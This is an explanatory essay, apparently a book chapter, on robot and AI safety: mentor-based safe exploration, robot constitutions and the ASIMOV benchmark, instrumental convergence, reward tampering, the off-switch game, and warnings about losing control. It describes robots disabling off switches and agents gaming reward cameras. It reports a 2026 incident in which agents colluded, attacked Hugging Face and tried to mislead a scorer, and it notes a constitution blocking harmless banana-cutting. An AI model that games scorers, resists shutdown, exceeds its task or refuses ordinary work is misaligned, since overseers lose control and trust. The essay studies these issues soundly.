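Real mentors are usually more predictable than this. Suppose a mentor hands someone a cup only if the drink is below a temperature limit that the robot doesn't know. If the mentor hands over a cup at 50 degrees, the robot can infer that they would also hand over one at 40.

Learning theory measures this with the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the candidate rules allow every possible combination of answers. For the cups it is 1, because no temperature limit would make a mentor refuse the cooler of two cups and hand over the hotter one. In the patternless world it grows with the number of sections. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the dimension is finite and the situations are reasonably spread out, a learner can bring both its regret and its rate of asking towards zero. The same result holds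 even when an adversary picks the situations, provided a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the 2025 follow-up by Plaut, Russell and two colleagues, turns the method into a rule that engineers could add to other learning algorithms:

1. The ordinary algorithm proposes an action.
2. The robot searches the mentor's stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
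3. If that situation is further away than a set distance, the robot asks. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Suppose the set distance is 5 degrees, and the robot has seen the mentor hand over cups at 40 and 45 degrees and refuse to hand over one at 72. The robot now proposes to hand over a cup at 70 degrees. The situation looks familiar because it is only 2 degrees from one the robot has seen. But the closest cup the mentor handed over was 25 degrees away, so the robot asks for help.

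Asking could still take up a lot of someone's time. In the follow-up's theorem on avoiding catastrophe, the number of questions over T rounds grows no faster than about

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a robot whose situations differ only in temperature would ask about 32,000 questions in a million rounds, or 3% of the time. If it took ten quantities to describe a situation, the limit would be 53%, and bringing it down to 10% would take 10²² rounds. A kitchen probably needs far more than ten. These are worst-case limits and a real robot might ask much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

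### A person who can block the robot

William Saunders and colleagues proposed a more direct method in *Trial without Error* (2017). The learner explores while a person watches and blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to keyhole surgery because it interferes so little with a learner that otherwise works. They consider it better than Mentee wherever people can recognise risky actions as they arise.

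Somebody has to watch every action, though. Safety Gym's simpler robots needed 10 million steps of training. At ten actions a second, one person would have to watch for 278 hours, or about seven working weeks. Nobody can judge ten actions a second, and if the robot waited two seconds for approval each time, the same training would take nearly three working years.

A classifier trained on the person's decisions could save labour by taking over as an automatic safety filter. It would probably be least reliable for rare dangers, because the person would have blocked too few of them to provide many examples.

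### Asimov's First Law

Written rules need much less labour, because people can write them once and give them to every robot. The most famous are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

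A robot can follow the First Law only if it can already predict which of its actions would harm people. The law forbids the widget arm to hit a worker but doesn't specify which motor commands would do so. If the arm has to learn that by trial and error, it must hit someone, and so break the law, before it knows which commands to avoid. The ban on allowing harm through inaction is even harder to follow, because the robot has to predict what will happen to everyone nearby if it does nothing.

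The law also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A home robot could hardly move near its owner if any chance of injury were forbidden, and if a small chance is permitted, someone has to decide how small. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because operating means injuring the patient. Changing the rule to "minimise harm" would allow the surgery, but the robot would need an even better model to compare harms.

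A rule against injury is therefore a remedy for indifference, but it does little about ignorance.

### Robot constitutions

For decades, nobody could write Asimov's laws in a form a robot could use. When asked about the laws in 2009, roboticists objected that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Large language models have largely removed that obstacle. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that designers put at the start of a model's instructions so that the model can check proposed actions against them.

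Google DeepMind researchers first wrote such a constitution by hand. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wanted to cover more unusual situations, so they generated rules from pictures. They started with an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera and had AI models add something that could make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with a rule to prevent the bad ones. One resulting rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. They used another process to find cases where a rule gave the wrong answer and amend the rule.

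To test the rules, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of situations and instructions based on such images, hospital injury reports and science fiction. In most questions, the model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with people. The researchers also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

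| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement with people, adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal use, the rules made only a modest difference, and even that may be an overestimate because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. On the questions from injury reports, Asimov's laws slightly lowered Gemini's score, from 89.7% to 87.6%, though that subset had only 163 human labels. The rules mattered much more when the model's own judgement was bad. A specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, still works in that case because applying it takes no sense of right and wrong.

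The 128 rules ran to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, which makes them slow for a robot to process and hard for people to check. Rules can also block harmless actions. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

One of the generated constitutions includes a rule against swinging the robot's arm rapidly and randomly. The rule fits the flailing widget arm, but that arm's policy doesn't take text as input. A constitution can stop a robot from accepting a task such as handing hot coffee to a child, but how the arm moves during an accepted task depends mostly on other safeguards.

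### Newer results on ASIMOV

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues published a second version of the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (September 2025). They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, among other models. When these three read a short description of a scene, they picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, which is closer to what a robot needs to know before it tries something. The best models scored 74% on that task.

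Accuracy at recognising risks was also lower in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The researchers also asked the models when a humanoid robot would have had its last chance to prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a gripper moving at one metre per second to travel 75 centimetres.

In another test, the models had to follow rules about a robot's body. For instance, given that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg, they had to point out the objects in a picture that it could safely pick up. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After extra training on just 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models broke them less often than any of the others, so some of this weakness is probably easy to fix.

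All three companies have released stronger models since then, but the published evidence on the newer robotics models is thin. Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that helps robots interpret scenes, in April 2026. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the software vendor Labellerr, reports that Google's robotics models beat its general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% in text and 10% in video on tasks based on injury reports. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls the next version the company's safest and claims significant gains in following safety instructions and on a test of human proximity. These are Google's claims about its own products, and buyers can't tell from a relative gain how often the robot will still be wrong.

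Benchmarks are also starting to test whether a robot involves a person when it should. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises earlier tests for relying on narrow judgements, such as whether to accept or refuse an instruction. Its own tests include the choice between recovering alone and letting a human take over.

### If the mentor isn't paying attention

A person who blocks dangerous actions has to notice each one in time. Suppose the risk without a supervisor is again 1 in 10,000 per episode, and the supervisor catches nine dangerous actions out of ten. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance of an injury falls from 63% to about 9.5%. But the supervisor may catch fewer than that, because dangerous actions would be rare. At the pace of FIND, the arm that chose its own practice, a supervisor watching round the clock would see one every five or six days, and most people would stop concentrating long before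 then.

A robot that asks questions at least tells the mentor when to pay attention. But a careless answer can do more damage than a missed warning, because the robot reuses it. If the mentor absent-mindedly approves a cup at 70 degrees, the robot in the earlier example will then hand over every cup between 65 and 75 degrees without asking. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers at once. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for an answer, but a humanoid can't do that halfway through lifting someone.

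Plaut, Zhu and Russell promise only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor. They argue that a dangerous application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

A model can check written rules at every step without the fatigue that affects human teachers. But the video results suggest that it can fail to detect what is happening, in which case it won't apply the relevant rule.

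### If nobody recognises the danger

Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid many dangerous actions without knowing they are dangerous, simply because the actions are complicated or unfamiliar. Someone might always clean the bathroom with a single product and have no idea that mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner releases a toxic gas. If that person is supervising a robot that proposes to mix them, they will let it go ahead.

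The follow-up's rule about when to ask works better here. The robot has never seen the mentor mix the two products, so it asks, and the mentor shows it how to clean with one. The mentor's habits protect everyone even though the mentor doesn't know why they matter. Mentee offers less protection. It wouldn't mix the products as an experiment, but it might mix them without asking if it wrongly predicted that doing so would earn more reward.

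Asking for help fails when a dangerous situation looks like a safe one. A robot that has learned to help one patient out of a chair may treat a second patient with brittle bones as nearly identical to the first. The follow-up discusses a similar problem with spots on X-rays, where the risk might jump once a spot is larger than 3 mm. It suggests that a good description would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as far apart. That is correct, but a robot can have such a description only if its designers or its training data have already captured the difference.

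Nobody can write a specific rule against a danger that nobody has thought of. A general rule can help a little. One of the generated constitutions, for example, tells the robot to seek guidance in unfamiliar situations, but the robot still has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot that learns about the world only through text. Someone tells it to deliver the cake it is carrying on its back, but the cake is really a bomb. No constitution would stop that delivery, because the robot would apply its rules to delivering a cake.

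## The argument that a capable machine may pursue the wrong goal

A robot that delivers a bomb because it takes it for a cake lacks knowledge, and so does an arm that flails. Another worry concerns machines that can predict the results of their actions very well. The argument combines four claims, which different authors put forward between 1960 and 2022:

1. People may give a machine a purpose that they don't really want.
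2. Greater intelligence won't correct the purpose, because intelligence can serve almost any goal.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on and to gain resources.
4. A machine that learns from reward may find that controlling the reward pays better than doing the task.

If all four are true, a capable machine could work against people even though nobody built it to be hostile. Critics dispute parts of this argument, often because they are thinking of a different kind of machine.

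### A purpose that nobody really wanted

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against giving machines badly chosen purposes in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Machines of his day had learned to play checkers well enough to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener concluded that a machine can exceed its designer's limits, which makes it effective and dangerous.

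Wiener thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a future war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win under those rules while destroying the country. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

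Wiener warned that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it "is the purpose which we really desire". A stop button doesn't solve the problem if nobody knows when to press it. Wiener compared this lack of information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient can't stand up, even if his muscles work perfectly, because he gets no information about where his limbs are.

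Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected in a 2019 Facebook exchange that people can change a machine's purpose once they notice the mistake. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, answered that this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and changed it only later. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

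Correction works best when harm is slow, visible and reversible. Engineers could fix the widget arm's reward after a week of poor work, but not during a collision, because the force peaks within milliseconds. Correction also requires the machine to let people change its purpose.

### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against relying on a sufficiently intelligent machine to recognise a foolish goal and drop it. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a machine is places almost no restriction, in principle, on its final goal, meaning a goal the machine pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A machine could therefore plan brilliantly and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach.

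Some philosophers believe that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. If they are right, a superintelligent machine might become good simply by thinking. Bostrom replies that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral facts. This reply is fair, but it works partly because he defines intelligence narrowly.

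The thesis also concerns only what is possible. Bostrom notes that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither claim shows how likely engineers are to build one with a harmful goal.

The weaker claim is enough to show that we cannot assume more training will correct a learning robot's goal. More training makes the widget arm better at maximising its reward, but the learning loop never compares that reward with what the designer meant.

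*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, raises a different objection, that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of options it searches. A chess program searches through legal moves, and threatening the opponent isn't one of them, so the program won't do it however skilled it becomes.

The objection is convincing for chess programs but weaker for a robot arm. The arm's options are motor commands, and covering a stop button takes the same kind of commands as picking up a widget. FIND, the arm that chose what to practice, falls between the two because it could attempt only eight tasks and make only small corrections to its movements.

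### Reasons to stay switched on

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that even harmless goals can lead to harmful behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he described "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His main example in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that leads to shutdown scores very badly against its goal. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

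Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. A machine pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal, and some instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of their other aims. A machine could protect its off switch for a similar reason, without fear or any wish to live.

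Russell's coffee-fetching robot reduces the argument to a small calculation. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise. Someone may switch it off on the way, with probability q. The robot can first disable the switch, but this lowers its chance of delivering the coffee by c, perhaps because it might fall over in the attempt. Its expected rewards are

- leave the switch alone: 1 − q;
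- disable the switch: 1 − c.

The robot disables the switch whenever q is greater than c. In Russell's own, harsher version, the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing it carries no penalty, so the best policy is to press it however small q is.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who took part in the exchange, disputed that assumption. He said killing people is risky because they would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so c in the formula would be large. If q is 1% and c is 5%, the robot leaves the switch alone. He added that a robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell answered that he had described the best policy for the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

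Zador is right that violence would seldom be the best policy, but a robot may have much easier options. It could leave a shopping bag in front of its stop button, or wait until its owner is out to do a job she objects to. These actions take so little effort that even a small chance of interruption could make them worthwhile.

Whether a machine seeks more resources also depends on its goal and circumstances. A coffee robot needs a charged battery, for example, but probably has no use for a second kitchen. Bostrom points out that seeking more resources may not be worthwhile for a machine that has no easy way to gain and use them. Competition from equally powerful machines could also remove the opportunity.

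### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun and Zador had started the exchange with an opinion piece in Scientific American, which argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun had also told the BBC that nobody would build human drives such as self-preservation into robots. Russell replied that nobody needs to, because the coffee robot has a reason to prevent itself from being switched off even though it is rewarded only for fetching coffee.

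On this narrow question Russell is right, as the formula shows. LeCun then said that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines and still give them stupid objectives. He offered several safeguards:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would include safeguard terms in the objective and a way to add more later.
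- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

He compared the omission of safeguards to building cars without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which no manufacturer would do.

In the coffee example, the designer can add a safeguard term that subtracts P points for disabling the switch. The robot then disables it only when q is greater than c + P. Since q can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1 point is always enough. But the penalty applies only to actions the designer counts as disabling the switch, which may not include the shopping bag case. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

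The claim that self-preservation ends with the delivery is true of one cup of coffee, but it helps less with a job that never ends, such as keeping a house tidy. Bostrom had also considered limited goals, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. A machine with that goal could keep checking the count, and gather resources to check again, as long as checking carried no penalty. A small penalty for time would prevent this, and the widget arm is already subject to one.

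Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Alex Turner later wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought the other side made some good points, but found the whole discussion confused.

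The coffee robot example was one source of confusion. *Fetch the coffee*, a forum reply, explains that the concern is about a general agent that has no built-in coffee routine and has to work out how to get coffee. It is not about a single-purpose coffee machine on wheels, which might occasionally scald someone. LeCun made the related point that engineers trained the AI of 2019 in advance and it then carried out its task without referring to the objective, so it could not invent a new strategy. Most learning robots on sale still work this way.

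### The effect of better learning

More knowledge makes most exploration accidents rarer, but it can increase the danger that a machine will stop people from switching it off. The machine has to understand its situation before it can find a reason to do this, and it needs skill to do it with little effort.

In the coffee formula, suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off. For a clumsy robot, disabling the switch might add a 5% chance of dropping the coffee, so it leaves the switch alone. After months of practice, disabling the switch might add only a 0.1% chance, so the robot disables it. The robot's goal is the same, but its predictions have improved. This is an example of indifference, one of the three routes to harm described at the beginning.

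Methods for safe exploration solve only part of the problem because they don't correct the goal. Omohundro doubted that barriers would help much with very powerful systems either, since a system intelligent enough to benefit from getting past a barrier will treat it as a problem to solve. But a steel fence can still contain a robot arm, however well the arm plans, if its motors are too weak to break the fence and it has no other way out.

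### Controlling the reward

A robot that learns from reward has to work out what the reward depends on. Suppose a camera above the widget arm's tray counts finished widgets and sends the arm one point for each. The points could depend on finished widgets or on anything the camera counts as one. On an ordinary day, both explanations fit the evidence equally well.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that rewards are fundamentally ambiguous. People might send a large reward to show that something about the world pleases them, but an advanced learner might conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them. No observation could refute this conclusion, and the learner would then have reason to take control of how its reward arrives. Two of the three researchers also worked on the theorem about learners that try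 everything.

An experiment can be worthwhile even if the learner thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the arm finishes one widget a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. If it waved a photograph of a widget at the camera once a second, and the camera counted each wave, it would earn 28,800 points. Suppose the arm gives this only a 1% chance of working and needs a minute to find out. It gives up one point for the test and can expect to gain about

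0.01 × (28,800 − 480) ≈ 283 points.

The arm therefore tries the photograph. If it works, the arm stops making widgets, and anyone who might take the photograph away becomes a threat to its future reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. Their paper's argument depends on several assumptions and concerns an agent far more capable than any widget arm.

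Omohundro had thought this problem could be avoided. A chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its win counter could change the number without winning, but a robot whose goal is to win actual games would gain nothing by doing that. He is right if designers can describe the goal in terms of the world and build a robot that uses their description. A robot that learns only from reward gets no such description, so it has to infer what the reward stands for.

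In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a design principle that addresses part of this problem, called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The robot judges every plan by its current reward rule. If the arm considered rewriting its rule to award 1,000 points per widget, it would score that plan by the current rule, and the plan would earn no extra points because it would produce no extra widgets.

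The photograph falsifies the information that goes into the rule without changing the rule itself, so preventing this kind of deception requires a separate safeguard. A robot that judges the future by its current rule might also have reason to stop engineers from changing that rule, which would undermine LeCun's plan to update objectives.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several other remedies and their concerns about each. One is myopia, which means making the learner count only reward in the near future. If the arm counted only the next minute, the photograph would have a 1% chance of bringing 60 points, or 0.6 on average. A widget brings one point, so the arm would go on making widgets. But if it estimated the chance at 2%, the photograph would be worth 1.2 points on average, so even a myopic arm might try it. Another remedy is imitation learning, in which the machine copies people instead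 of maximising a reward.

A more basic objection is that a trained system may not pursue reward at all. Training strengthens whatever actions earned reward in the past, and the finished policy may contain no representation of reward or of the camera. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes this question among the challenges to Cohen's argument. The objection seems right for a simple policy that turns camera images into motor commands, but it is less reassuring for a system that predicts the results of different plans and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

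### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to give the robot the goal of benefiting the person, but leave it uncertain about what would benefit them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out when such a robot would let someone switch it off.

The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

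Suppose a home robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this would be worth 10 points to its owner, and a 30% chance that it would cost her 20, because she needs some of them. The expected values are

- act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1;
- switch itself off: 0;
- propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot waits to see whether its owner switches it off. If she does, that is evidence that she needs the papers, so stopping is best for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

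The result depends on the robot treating the switch as information. If it believed that its owner pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, less than acting at once.

The table gives the expected values for the same papers when the robot is more confident, and when the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, since real people make mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that she wants the papers thrown out | Act at once | Wait, owner never wrong | Wait, owner wrong 10% of the time |
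|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 70% confidence, the robot lets its owner switch it off even if she makes mistakes. At 99%, it does so only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. At 100%, any chance of a mistake makes it better to bypass her. Bypassing a person can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

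The main criticism of the remedy is that it depends on the robot's doubt about what people want, which learning tends to remove. A robot that has lived with someone for years may be nearly certain of what she wants. Little is lost if it is right, but if its model of her wishes leaves something out, it may be confidently wrong and ignore her just when she most needs to stop it. The paper leaves errors in the robot's model to future work but warns that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

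The paper also states that its result assumes the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the papers matter, and then decide what to do. A visitor is less protected than the owner, because the robot is trying to benefit the owner and values the visitor's safety only as much as it thinks the owner does.

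Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two other approaches. One adjusts the goal to make the robot indifferent to shutdown, but at best this leaves it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The other uses learning methods that can reach the best policy for a given reward as if nobody had interrupted the training, but this doesn't ensure that a robot following that policy will let people switch it off.

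### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to break into target software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. During the test, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's first account, that those agents were trying to steal solutions.

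METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had been looking for a general way to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do.

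The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the data, so many worked on ways to mislead it or alter their own records. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built that check. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, though at least one refused and called the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

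This is strong evidence that capable systems can pursue a high score instead of the task the score is meant to measure, and can find strategies that nobody gave them. It also makes LeCun's 2019 description of AI that can't depart from its training out of date, at least for software. It is suggestive but weaker support for Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument. The agents tried to control how their work was scored, but a test score isn't necessarily the reward that shaped a system during training. They may have carried over habits from training without pursuing reward itself.

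The evidence on self-preservation is weaker still. METR's main findings are about scoring, and some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. That doesn't look like each agent protecting itself, but it is compatible with Bostrom's theory, because he noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy.

METR inferred the agents' motives from their messages and written reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise. A forum commenter called OpenAI's terms of access extremely restrictive. The Decoder reported that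 METR had documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

### From software agents to robots

No robot took part in the attack, and it isn't evidence that a warehouse arm is about to disable its stop button. The agents could write programs, communicate with hundreds of others and try many ideas quickly. A typical robot policy can't do any of this, because it only outputs movements, and a failed physical experiment takes time and may break something.

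The evidence matters more for robots that take instructions from a general-purpose AI model, like the humanoid described earlier that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen. If the model searches for ways to score well without doing the job, the robot's body gives it more ways to do that. Whether the robot would harm anyone depends on what it could reach, how its movements were limited, and whether a person was in the way of its scoring well.

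Some robots already learn from an automated scorer. FIND's scorer was a vision-language model that judged photographs of the table, though the limits on FIND left the arm little room to find ways to fool it. A more capable robot might learn to place a mug so that, from the camera's position, it appeared to be hanging on its stand when it was not. Keeping the scorer out of the robot's control, as Zhou and colleagues advise, would stop the robot from rewriting it. Stopping the robot from influencing a scorer that relies on a camera would be much harder, because the robot can move the objects in front of the camera.

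## Warnings about losing control of advanced AI

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined building a thinking machine with television cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands. He wrote that it would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He put the plan aside as too slow and impractical, and suggested starting with machines without bodies that worked on games, languages and mathematics. Most of the famous warnings since then have been about what a machine might work out, whether or not it has a body.

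### Machines that design their successors

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing proposed teaching a machine much as one teaches a child. A schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Before each choice, the machine would look up how its earlier choices in similar situations had turned out. Turing also wanted to give it a random element. This design is close to reinforcement learning with exploration.

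Turing expected that once machines began to think, they would overtake people fairly soon. He reasoned that they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He had no working machine of this kind as evidence.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under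 control, but he didn't explain how to make it docile.

Good's argument also leaves out how much better each machine would be and how long it would take to build. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common model in which A stands for capability and

dA/dt = k·Aʳ.

If r is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and in the model A becomes infinite by a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The model would stop fitting reality before that date, though perhaps only after A had risen enormously.

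He argues that the time each AI takes to produce its successor matters more than earlier models suggested. If every generation takes six months, only two fit into a year, so capability stays finite however large each improvement is. But if the first successor takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 12 months. An unlimited number of generations then fit into one year, and capability passes every limit even if each generation adds only a fixed amount. A true runaway therefore requires the time per generation to keep shrinking, with no minimum.

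### Hawking, Musk, Gates and two open letters

These ideas reached a mass audience in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. He said it could redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. Elon Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat and suggested that governments oversee it. In January 2015 Bill Gates wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that their intelligence would be a concern a few decades later.

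None of the three was an AI researcher, and their fame drew attention to the problem but added no evidence. Hawking's reasoning is essentially Good's, and his repeating it makes it neither stronger nor weaker. Gates made a forecast but gave little argument for it.

The open letter of January 2015 had stronger expert backing, because its signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. It was also much milder than the headlines about it. The signatories called AI's potential benefits huge and asked for research on avoiding the pitfalls. Oren Etzioni, who thought the media dwelt unfairly on AI's risks, also signed.

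An accompanying twelve-page document divided the research into four problems, which also apply to the widget arm:

- verification: does the arm do what its specification says?
- validity: was a specification that mentions only widgets the right one?
- security: can an outsider tamper with the arm?
- control: if the engineers got it wrong, can they still fix it?

The document judged that existing tools, among them reinforcement learning, would not be enough to control a superintelligent system.

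In May 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no argument, so people could sign it for quite different reasons. It is good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but it can't show that they were right.

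Critics replied that speculation about extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, objected that some of the people raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies building the technology.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed that.

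One of his reasons was that digital systems can share knowledge in a way brains can't. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network, let each learn from different data, and combine the changes so that every copy gains what the others learned. A person has to put knowledge into words, and the listener has to learn it again.

The other reason was efficiency. The chatbots of 2023 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet they stored far more facts than any one person knows. Hinton concluded that their learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. One objection is that they were also trained on vastly more text than any person could read, which suggests that they learn less from each example. Hinton answered that a trained network can pick up a new task from a few examples, as people do, and that people also start with a great deal of earlier learning.

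The argument about sharing is the stronger of the two, because it describes how the technology works. It also applies to robots. A hundred robot arms could share what each learned about opening a drawer, but each arm would still have to pull its drawer at ordinary speed.

Hinton also argues that almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to seek control. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within three decades, but there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate such a figure. He is one of the world's leading experts on neural networks, though his expertise is a much better guide to how they learn than to when something will happen. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten, but ten years later hospitals still train them.

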